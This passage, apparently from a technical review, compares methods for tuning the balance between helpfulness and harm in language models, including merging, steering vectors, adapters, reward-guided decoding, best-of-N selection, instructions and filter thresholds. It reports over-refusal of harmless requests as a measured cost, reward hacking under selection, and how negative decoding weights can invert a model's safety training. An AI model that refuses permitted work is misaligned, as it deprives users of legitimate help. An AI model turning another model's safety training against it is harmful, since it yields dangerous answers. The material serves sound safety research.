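At 0.5, merging almost reproduced the directly trained model. The study excludes that target from its averages. Across the other targets, merged models differed from the directly trained models by an average of 1.11 points in helpfulness and 1.18 in harm, while the nearest trained models differed by 1.06 and 2.32. Choosing from only three trained models, at 0, 0.5 and 1, increased the gaps to 2.01 and 2.79. Every target lay halfway between two trained weights, which is the hardest case for choosing the nearest model, and the study did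 not test merges at any other share.

Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly when the exact behaviour at a weight matters. But they did only one direct training run per weight, and the results were erratic. The model trained at 0.7 was less helpful and more harmful than the one trained at 0.6, and the model trained at 0.9 was also worse on both measures than the one trained at 0.8. At 0.3, the merged model beat the directly trained one on both scores. A merged model that closely matches one particular training run may therefore not give an operator a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

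Comparing the merged model with a coin flip is a stricter test. Sending half of the requests to the 0.2 model and half to the 0.4 model would give an average helpfulness of 1.71 and harm of 3.96, both better than the merged model's 1.41 and 4.37. At all five targets, the merged model was 0.06 to 0.45 points less helpful than a coin flip between its neighbours with the same average harm. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they go against the first hypothesis of *Rewarded soups*. Merging still has a practical advantage over the coin flip because every request goes to the same model.

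### Steering vectors

Merging needs at least two trained models. Steering needs only one, and works on its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads and writes. To build a simple steering vector for refusal, a researcher records the activations on harmful requests that the model refuses and on harmless ones that it answers, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. During use, the operator adds this vector **v** to the activations **h** at a chosen layer:

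$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + k\,\mathbf{v} .$$

The strength *k* sets how hard the vector pushes towards refusal. The push is the same for every request, including harmless ones. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that a standard refusal vector cut harmful compliance on Qwen2.5-7B from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found eleven refusal directions in language models, for cases such as hate speech, questions too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions differed considerably, but steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between proper refusals and over-refusal. At the steering strengths they report for Gemma-2-9B, the model refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at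 least 93% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 50%, the same as if it had refused everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, steering along the direction for vague questions made the model express confusion.

Switching to another refusal direction therefore helps an operator little. Optimising the intervention for both goals at once may help more. On the same model, the method in *OPIUM* brought compliance with harmful requests to 27.5% and full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, both better than without steering. However, the method gave up most of the standard vector's safety gain, and on Llama-3.1-8B it recovered only two points of compliance with harmless requests.

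### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained the add-on on examples of good conduct. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, none containing a harmful request. They also had it write a similar number based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. They trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first, to remove what both had picked up from the style of the documents. A layer then uses

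$$W + k\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K) ,$$

where *C* marks the constitution adapter and *K* the control. The subtraction here is exact, because it applies to the products and not to the separate factors. They also built a steering version, in which the size of the push depends on the current activations and can fall to zero.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, with three training runs of each kind, all at the default strength of *k* = 1. Against attacks that build up over several messages, subtracting the adapters raised the share of attempts the model resisted by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from a standard refusal vector. Written safety instructions worked about as well as the adapters against fixed, single-message attacks, but much less well over several messages. The instructions also lost their effect when Lowet and Kurzeja put a long stretch of a 1908 book about horses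 between them and the attack, while the adapters, which act at every token, kept working.

Along with these gains, over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points on average, about as much as with the refusal vector. Knowledge and mathematics scores fell little, but the adapter version cut the pass rate on a coding test from 46% to about 25%, and accuracy in calling software tools fell by 8 to 18 points. The steering version lost only 6 to 10 points on coding. Lowet and Kurzeja call the losses moderate, but an operator whose product writes code would probably disagree. The refusal vector lowered coding scores by about two points and tool use by one.

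They then tested strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 for the new add-ons and 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 for the refusal vector. Over-refusal and resistance to attack both rose fairly smoothly with strength. Against multi-message attacks, the adapter gave a better trade-off than the refusal vector at every strength. The steering version resisted more attacks than the refusal vector only at *k* = 1 and above, where over-refusal was higher.

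This kind of control suits an operator with several products. The subtracted adapter has about 426,000 parameters and the model has more than four billion, so the tutor and the hospital can share one set of weights and differ only in *k*. Lowet and Kurzeja also suggest raising the strength when a monitor flags a session, instead of ending the conversation. They did not test attackers who can see the adapter and optimise against it.

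### Finding a strength that meets a budget

A strength of 1 does not correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers. Joad and colleagues used strengths of 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 100 for Gemma-2-9B to get similar levels of refusal. The strengths differ partly because activations are larger in some models than in others. For this reason, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from flattering the user, tests a range of strengths on Gemma that is ten times the range for Qwen.

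The same adapter strength can have different effects even when the model and training recipe stay the same. The three training runs of the Lowet and Kurzeja adapter differed only in their random seed, but at *k* = 1 they raised over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, by 7, 16 and 35 points. An operator who retrains the adapter and keeps the old strength could therefore get a model that refuses many more or many fewer harmless requests.

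The effect of steering is also not proportional to its strength. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the open model Tülu-3-8B refused 16% of harmless XSTest requests without steering, 50% at a strength of 2 and 98% at 4. At 8, it refused them all, and 28% of its responses had degenerated. More strength can also make a model less safe. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that refusals of unsafe requests by two small Qwen3 models peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at larger values, probably because steering disrupted the models' reasoning.

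To meet a budget, the operator therefore has to test several strengths on labelled requests and choose one. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which scales an edit to a small part of the weights, does this with a 10% cap on refusals of harmless requests. For requests about crime, Llama-3.1-8B met the cap at a strength of 0.7 and refused 84% of harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B refused only 67% of harmful requests even at a strength of 1.85, and it refused 10.8% of harmless ones, just over the cap. To guarantee that the budget holds for new requests, the operator needs a separate calibration step with a margin for chance. The search also has to stay within the range where increasing the strength reduces harm.

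These methods still depend on earlier training. Tsoi and Dönmez spent about 985 GPU-hours training models for their two studies, and each constitutional adapter was trained on about 45 million tokens of text that Claude generated. A plain refusal vector, by contrast, needs only a few hundred prompts and no training.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, turned such a vector into a small weight patch. They extracted the vector once from a safety-trained model and applied the patch to other people's fine-tuned versions of the same model. Across eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the original's, and the patch raised them by 8.5 points with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On Qwen3-1.7B, safety gains came with a larger increase in over-refusal and a larger loss of general ability. The patch avoids a new training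 run but depends on the original developer's safety training.

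## Steering generation with reward and cost scores

An operator can also use scores for helpfulness and harm to choose what the model writes, either token by token or by picking among finished answers. Unlike weight merging and steering vectors, this leaves the model's internal calculations unchanged. A formula outside the model balances the two scores, so the tutor and the hospital can use different settings on the same model.

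### The distribution that training aims for

Preference training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL term. For a given prompt, a known formula gives the best possible distribution of answers:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)} .$$

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best distribution, rewrite the training objective for any model π:

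$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other model can do better. Researchers call π\* a tilted distribution because it shifts the original model's probability towards answers with high scores.

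Fine-tuning builds an approximation of π\* into the weights. But the formula uses only the original model's probabilities and a score, so in principle an operator could apply it at generation time and change the score for each product. The obstacle is that computing Z(x) requires scoring every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible answers of 20 tokens, which is far too many to score.

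### Multiplying the predictions of tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid the sum by using models that developers have already tuned. Suppose one copy of a model, π₁, was trained on a helpfulness reward r₁, and another, π₂, on a harmlessness reward r₂, with the same starting model and the same β. The operator wants a weight *w* on helpfulness. The target distribution is then

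$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(w r_1 + (1-w) r_2)/\beta} \;=\; \big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_1/\beta}\big]^{w}\,\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_2/\beta}\big]^{1-w} \;\propto\; \pi_1^{\,w}\,\pi_2^{\,1-w} .$$

The middle step works because the two weights add to one, so the powers of π<sub>ref</sub> multiply to π<sub>ref</sub>. The final expression contains no reward model. The operator multiplies the two tuned models' probabilities, each raised to its weight, and multi-objective decoding does this for each next token.

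Suppose the nurse has asked about a dangerous dose, and the next word could be "about", which leads to a number, or "something", which leads to advice to ask a pharmacist. The helpful model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At equal weights, the products are

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.28, \qquad \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.42 ,$$

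and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A coin flip between the two models would give 0.45 and 0.55, which is not very different. The gap widens when one model nearly rules a word out. If the harmless model gave "about" a probability of 0.001, the product rule would choose it 6% of the time and the coin flip 40%. Either model can therefore come close to vetoing a word.

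Shi and colleagues always take the most likely token instead of sampling. Under this rule, the chosen word in the first version of the example switches from "something" to "about" when *w* passes 0.61.

They compared the method with weight merging and with retraining, mostly on 7-billion-parameter models. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method's frontier was generally above those of both alternatives. On an assistant task that weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally, its total reward was 12.8% higher than merging's. On a test of safety against helpfulness, it generally did better than merging but slightly worse than MODPO.

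Merging requires models with the same architecture and starting point. Multi-objective decoding only requires that the models divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues could therefore combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality.

| Weights (coding, safety, general) | Coding score | Mathematics score | Toxicity (lower is better) |
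|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7 | 33 | 5 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44 | 0.58 |

The last combination beat the coding model on all three measures. Equal weights almost eliminated toxic text but lowered the coding score below that of any of the three models alone. As with merging, someone has to test each combination.

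The weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to one. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model a weight of 5 and a harmless one a weight of −4, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined system encouraged a user who asked about arson. Anyone who can read the token probabilities of both models can therefore use the safety training of one to make the other more dangerous.

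### Why the next token is harder than the whole answer

The derivation above is for whole answers, and applying the product rule one token at a time changes the result. Suppose both tuned models are equally likely to begin with A or B. After A, they agree on the rest of the answer. After B, each gives 99% probability to a continuation that the other gives 1%. Applied to whole answers with equal weights, the rule would begin with A 83% of the time, because each continuation of B has a very low probability under one of the models. Applied token by token, it begins with A only half the time, because it uses only the models' 50–50 probabilities for the first token and ignores their later disagreement. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this token-by-token shortcut may reduce performance.

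An exact token-level method would need to know how good an answer is likely to become after each possible next token. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, train a small value model for each objective to predict this. The original model proposes its most likely next tokens, each value model estimates the final score that each token would lead to, and the operator's weights combine the estimates. The result tilts the original probabilities in the same way as before:

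$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_m w_m\, V_m(s,a)\Big) ,$$

where *s* is the text so far, *a* is a candidate token and V<sub>m</sub> is the estimate for objective *m*. Training the value models takes several rounds. If the training examples all come from the original model, the estimates assume that the original model will finish the answer, so they undervalue good answers that it would rarely write. Carleton and colleagues therefore generate each new round of examples with the system that the previous round produced.

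On Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this gave a wider frontier than multi-objective decoding or merging. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a language-model judge preferred its answers to those of multi-objective decoding in 56.5% of comparisons at the smaller size and 59.5% at the larger. With only 100 test prompts, both margins could be due to chance. In nearly two-thirds of comparisons at the smaller size, the judge preferred a model trained to read the weights from its prompt over this method, but that model responded poorly to changes in the weights.

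The operator still has to choose the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) removes this choice by giving the most weight to whichever objective is doing worst at that point in the answer. This protects against neglecting an objective entirely, but it would give the tutor and the hospital the same balance, and neither could specify a budget.

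### Requiring a minimum harmlessness score

A weighted sum rewards extra harmlessness even when the answer is already safe. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) instead propose SITAlign, which maximises helpfulness while keeping a harmlessness score above a cut-off. They call this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option rather than searching for the best one.

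Their evidence that harmlessness levels off comes from answers by the open model Zephyr-7B to prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. The researchers divided the scores into six equal ranges, with 20 answers in each, and asked GPT-4 whether each answer was harmless. The share of harmless answers rose with the score, and was about 90% or higher for answers scoring at least −12. They therefore suggest choosing a cut-off in advance by comparing scores with GPT-4's judgements, and refining it with human judgements where available.

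With 20 answers in a range, one verdict changes the result by five percentage points. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, 10% of answers above the cut-off are harmful, five times the tutor's budget of 2%. The tutor would need a higher cut-off and far more labelled answers to choose it. The hospital, with a budget of 6%, would also need a higher cut-off.

SITAlign enforces the cut-off one token at a time. It takes ten candidate tokens, has a model complete the answer from each one, and scores the completions for helpfulness and harmlessness. This gives two estimates for each candidate, V₁ and V₂. It then chooses a distribution over the candidates that solves

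$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_2] \ge \text{cut-off} .$$

The solution tilts the original probabilities by V₁ + λV₂, where λ is the weight on harmlessness. Unlike a fixed weight, λ adjusts to the request because the method recalculates it for each token. If a child asks about fractions, every candidate is likely to clear the cut-off, so λ is zero and only helpfulness counts. A request for help with a crime raises λ.

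However, the constraint applies only to the average score. If half of the probability goes to tokens with an expected score of −2 and half to tokens with −22, the average is −12 and the method accepts it, even though half of the answers are expected to score far below the cut-off. Finding the exact λ at every token would also be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation, which means that even the average may miss the cut-off.

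In the main tests, Chehade and colleagues chose cut-offs at which, half of the time, GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers at least as harmless as the original model's. The harmlessness cut-off was again −12. At that setting, GPT-4's ratings showed SITAlign's answers matching or beating the original model's on helpfulness 22.3% more often than multi-objective decoding's did. But multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, and a different weight would have made it more helpful and less harmless. The test compares only one setting of each method, so it does not establish which offers the better trade-off across settings.

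As the cut-off rose in a second experiment, the harmlessness ratings given by GPT-4 improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. This supports stopping at a cut-off, though the choice of −12 was also based on GPT-4's ratings.

### Finding the price of harm

Chittepu and colleagues start from a budget instead. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, takes the constrained problem that Safe RLHF solves by training and solves it with a single number that the operator can apply afterwards. Write *r* for the helpfulness score, *c* for the cost model's harm score and α for the budget on the average of *c*. With the KL term included and a price λ on harm, the problem becomes

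$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\alpha .$$

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary preference training with *r* − λ*c* as the reward, so the tilted formula gives the best distribution at once: π<sub>λ</sub> is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> exp((*r* − λ*c*)/β). Substituting it back leaves a function of λ alone,

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda\alpha .$$

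As long as some distribution keeps the average cost strictly below α, the λ that minimises *g* solves the original problem, so it is enough to search over one number instead of every possible distribution of answers.

The slope and curvature of *g* show how to find it:

$$g'(\lambda) = \alpha - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad g''(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big] .$$

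The slope is the budget minus the average cost, so it is zero when the average cost equals the budget. The curvature is a variance divided by β, which is never negative. The slope therefore never decreases as λ rises, so the average cost never increases. Raising λ shifts probability from answers with higher harm scores to answers with lower ones. If all answers to a prompt are equally harmful, the variance is zero and raising λ changes nothing.

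Because the average cost does not rise as λ increases, the operator can find the right λ by binary search. Suppose the search starts with the range from 0 to 20. If the average cost at λ = 10 is above the budget, the search continues between 10 and 20. Otherwise, it continues between 0 and 10. Ten such steps narrow the range to about 0.02. If the average cost is already within the budget at λ = 0, λ stays at 0.

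The search for λ needs no new text at each step. Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, scored them all once, and then recalculated the averages for each trial value of λ. They also repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and used a value of λ near the top of the resulting range to allow for chance.

In use, the simplest way to apply the price is best-of-N selection, which keeps whichever of N complete answers has the highest *r* − λ*c*. Suppose the model has written three answers to the nurse's question, with these invented scores:

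| Answer | *r* | *c* | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details of dangerous doses | 3.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Warning signs and when to call for help | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | **2.08** | 1.8 |
| A polite refusal with a helpline number | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | **3.0** |

The choice changes from the full details to the warning signs when λ passes 0.44, and to the refusal when λ passes 1. The hospital could use a low λ and the tutor a high one, with the same model and the same two scorers.

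### Tests on two small models

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers. They took prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. For Llama, they tried a series of budgets:

| Budget α | Price λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
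| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | cannot be met |

The system met every achievable harm budget. The weights it computed also show an operator where the frontier becomes steep, which guessed weights would not. Tightening the budget from −4.00 to −4.25 nearly triples the weight on harm, and tightening it to −4.50 multiplies the weight by another ten. At that point, almost all of the selected answers are already the least harmful ones available, so raising the weight further hardly reduces harm.

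They then compared the method with others on 1,024 prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen, using two dedicated 7-billion-parameter models to score helpfulness and harm. Best-of-20 with the calibrated harm penalty had the best trade-off, by these scores, of the methods that don't change the model's weights. On Llama, it was more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler way of training for safety, and about as harmless. By the same scores, a penalty of 0 was far too low and a penalty of 2 needlessly high, compared with the calibrated 0.6. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still had the best trade-off overall.

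The token-level methods did worse. On Llama, all three were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful. Two of them use scorers poorly suited to unfinished text. One applies a model trained on complete answers, and the other assumes that the opening of a preferred answer is itself preferable. The best of the three trains a value model to predict the final score, as Carleton and colleagues do.

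GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed between penalty weights of 0, 0.6 and 2. Across all methods and weights, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scorers. Chittepu and colleagues think that both of its ratings reflect a general impression of the answer, and they recommend trusting the dedicated scorers.

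That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same judge did find that answers from the best token-level method became steadily more harmless as λ rose, so it can detect the effect of a penalty on harm. Perhaps the 20 answers to a prompt differ in ways that affect a cost model's scores but that few readers would notice. An operator should have people label some of the selected answers before concluding that a higher λ has made the product safer.

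### How far best-of-N follows the formula

The budget calculation assumes that answers come from the tilted distribution π<sub>λ</sub>, but best-of-N only approximates it. The tilted distribution gives every answer some chance, while best-of-N always takes the top score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that, for a fixed number of answers, nothing guarantees in general that the two will be close. It proposes choosing among the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). The distance from the tilted distribution then shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper's result limits the KL distance to

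$$\log\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right) .$$

With 20 answers, this is 0.07 when β is 0.5 but 5.6 when β is 0.1, so a strong tilt needs many more answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that drawing a random number of answers each time and keeping the best also comes very close to the tilted trade-off.

For budgets, the mismatch matters less than it might seem, because raising the cost weight λ never raises the cost of the answer best-of-N chooses, as with the tilted distribution. Suppose answer 1 wins at λ₁ and answer 2 wins at a higher weight λ₂. Adding the inequalities for the two wins gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(*c*₁ − *c*₂) ≥ 0, so answer 2 cannot have the higher cost. In the nurse example, the chosen answer's cost falls from 2.0 to 0.2 to −1.0 as λ rises. An operator can therefore run the binary search on the costs of the answers best-of-N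 would choose, without using the tilted distribution. The search has to use the same N as the product, since a weight that works with 20 candidate answers may not work with five.

Best-of-N also cannot move far from the original model. Its KL distance is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.05 for 20 answers. Carleton and colleagues found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model moved it by 4.2 when they trained for harmlessness and by 17.8 when they trained for helpfulness. Best-of-N would need at least 190 answers per prompt to match the first distance and more than 140 million to match the second. This limit is most serious under attack, when a model may almost never write a safe answer for the scorer to find. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing among up to 20 candidate reasoning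 steps did not bring three attacked models up to the required safety score.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated weight on the cost score will be close to the right one, given enough prompts and enough answers to each. The proof offers little practical assurance. Even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight lies between 0 and 1, and β is 1, the proof requires more than nine million answers per prompt. The experiments used 20, and the evidence that this is enough comes from the tests. There is no such proof for token-level methods, where Chittepu and colleagues describe the weight as a heuristic.

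### Budgets on a score

As in Safe RLHF, a budget of −4 limits the cost model's average score, not the rate of harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two starting models had such different average cost scores. The tutor's operator, who wants at most 2% harmful answers, has to label a sample of answers at each weight on the cost score to find which average score corresponds to that rate. Later methods calibrate directly on labelled losses and give finite-sample guarantees.

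Selection can also make a scorer's mistakes more common, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, but both scorers rate them above all the others. A user who gets a single answer sees a harmful one 1% of the time. With the best of 20, the chance rises to 18%, and with the best of 100, to 63%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews several remedies, including one that adds the original model's log-probability of an answer to its score, so that unusual answers need a larger advantage to be selected. None of them corrects a scorer that is wrong about ordinary answers, so the operator should measure harm on the selected answers rather than on a random sample of the model's answers.

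### What the scoring costs

These methods replace some or all of the training with extra work on every request.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | One tuned model per objective | Every tuned model runs at every token |
| MAVIS | One small value model per objective | Value models score the likeliest tokens at every step |
| SITAlign | Reward models and a cut-off | Trial completions from ten candidate tokens at every step |
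| Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, best of 20 | Reward and cost models, and 40,000 scored answers to set λ | 19 more complete answers, and 40 scores |

Multi-objective decoding must keep several large models in memory, although adapters reduce the memory needed when the models share a base. MAVIS needs less memory, but training it takes considerable compute. For two objectives on a 13-billion-parameter model, Carleton and colleagues used 19.3 GPU-hours on data and value models, compared with just under 17 for fine-tuning the model once per objective.

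SITAlign requires by far the most computation. As described, it needs at least 20 trial completions per token for two objectives, so a 200-token answer takes about 4,000. Scoring blocks of text requires much less computation. With ten candidates at each step, a 128-token answer requires 1,280 evaluations per objective if the system scores every token, but only 80 if it scores blocks of 16 tokens, as the method of Son and colleagues allows. Scoring blocks does require the model to write ten versions of each one.

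With best-of-N, the operator can request the answers in parallel, so users need not wait 20 times as long, but they see nothing until the last answer is complete and scored. The added cost is harder to avoid. If a cheap model costs a hypothetical $1 per thousand requests, generating 20 answers to each request raises that to about $20, compared with $11 for single answers from the strong model.

Safe RLHF needs the same reward and cost models, so best-of-N avoids only the final stage of training. For a busy product whose limit on cost scores rarely changes, running that stage once is probably cheaper than generating 20 answers to every request.

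## Instructions, safety filters and reasoning effort

An operator with only API access to a model can generate several answers and keep the best, but has to pay for all of them. Written instructions, safety filters and reasoning-effort settings usually cost much less, and an operator can change them in minutes.

### Written instructions

Instructions can greatly change a recent model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was far less likely to comply with harmful requests in Anthropic's chat application, which gives it safety instructions, than through the API without them.

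Older models followed detailed rules less well. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) had specialists write rules for five imagined customers. A game studio allowed blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs, and a public prosecutor allowed discussion of bias in how attackers choose victims. Llama-3.1-8B received the prosecutor's rules and five worked examples, but still refused to suggest why all the targets in a case were male students of colour.

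Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA) trains a model once to follow such rules, which an operator can later change in the system prompt. The training data pairs each request with several sets of rules, each allowing some of eight kinds of risky content and forbidding the rest. Language models then judge possible answers. An answer gets a small penalty for each allowed risk it contains, a medium one for not addressing the request and a large one for each forbidden risk. DPO trains the model to prefer answers with no forbidden risks and a lower total penalty.

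These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four rows use rules built from the same risk categories as the training data.

| Setup | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Rules and worked examples | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| CoSA training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| CoSA training, with the model also filtering its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% |
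| CoSA training, rules involving new risk categories | 42.8% | 8.0% |

CoSA roughly doubled the share of useful answers but more than doubled the share that broke the rules. Having the model check its own answers removed some of these violations but also lowered the share of useful answers by 6.5 percentage points. The test requests are much riskier than ordinary traffic, so violation rates should be lower in deployment.

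Like any instruction, the rules don't set how often the model may break them. That still depends on the penalties the developer chose for training. A model that follows rules this closely would also follow dangerous ones, so Zhang and colleagues propose that the provider review each set of rules and that end users never write their own.

An operator can also give different instructions for different requests. *PrimeGuard* (2024) routes each request to one of several copies of a model, each with its own instructions. On the largest models tested, this raised the share of safe responses from 61% to 97%, and average helpfulness rose slightly.

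### Tuning an instruction with one number

Operators usually adjust the wording of a safety instruction by trial and error. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) replaced this with an automatic search in which one number, ρ, sets the balance between harm and over-refusal.

The search measures how strongly an instruction affects the model's activations. Write **a** for the activations entering part of a layer at the end of a request, and **a**′ for the same activations when the instruction comes first. Adding the instruction has the same effect there as multiplying by a matrix that stretches the activations in a single direction, by a factor of

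$$e = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}'}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2} .$$

In these experiments, a value near 1 meant that the instruction had little effect, and a larger value meant a stronger one. The search changes the instruction to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[e^2\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-e^2)^2\big] .$$

The first term strengthens the instruction on harmful requests, and the second penalises any effect on harmless ones. On Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, values of ρ up to 5 pushed harmful compliance below 2% but raised over-refusal above 50%. Values of 1,000 or more left the model close to where the original instruction had put it. Some searches improved on that instruction in both respects:

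| Instruction | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Original sentence | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Original plus readable text, ρ = 350 | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Original plus unrestricted text, ρ = 5 | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Numerical version that no text can express, ρ = 10 | 10.0% | 15.6% |

The operating point depends on both ρ and when the search stops. Low values of ρ mostly led to heavy over-refusal, but a search at ρ = 5 produced one of the better instructions in the table.

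Some of the apparent improvements were also due to chance. Dherin and colleagues saved every version that beat the original on both metrics for one set of requests, then tested these versions on another set. Only 31 of the 65 readable versions still beat the original. An operator who tries dozens of prompts and keeps the one with the best scores may likewise pick one that scored well by chance.

The search needs access to the model's activations, so an operator with only an API cannot run it. That operator could paste in text that someone else had found, but only text tuned for the same model is likely to work. Even then, the gains carried over unevenly to other test sets.

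### The threshold of a safety filter

A safety filter blocks any request or answer whose estimated probability of harm, *p*, is above a threshold *t*. By choosing *t*, the operator trades one kind of error against another:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(p \le t \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = P(p > t \mid \text{harmless}) .$$

Raising *t* never lowers the miss rate and never raises the false-alarm rate. This makes a threshold easier to adjust than the strength of a steering vector, where a higher setting can make a model less safe.

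Suppose that 100,000 requests arrive and 1% of them are harmful. The table compares two thresholds for an invented filter.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 99,000 | 1,980 (2%) | 297 (0.3%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 32% | 73% |

At the lower threshold, the filter blocks only 2% of harmless requests, but two-thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless because harmless requests are 99 times as common as harmful ones. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one stops 150 more harmful requests and blocks 1,683 more harmless ones, or about 11 for each additional harmful request stopped.

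The operator can set a limit on the rate of either error. The tutor might allow the filter to miss at most 10% of harmful requests, which only the lower threshold achieves. The hospital might allow false alarms on at most 1% of harmless requests, which only the higher threshold achieves. If the limit is on misses, the best choice is the highest threshold that meets it, since this gives the fewest false alarms. If the limit is on false alarms, the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets it, since this misses the fewest harmful requests. An operator who sets both limits may find that no threshold meets them, and would then need a better classifier.

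The operator also has to decide what the budget is a percentage of. If the tutor's operator accepts harmful answers on 2% of all requests, the tutor needs no filter, because only 1% of requests in this example are harmful. A budget on the share of harmful requests that get through the filter is more useful here.

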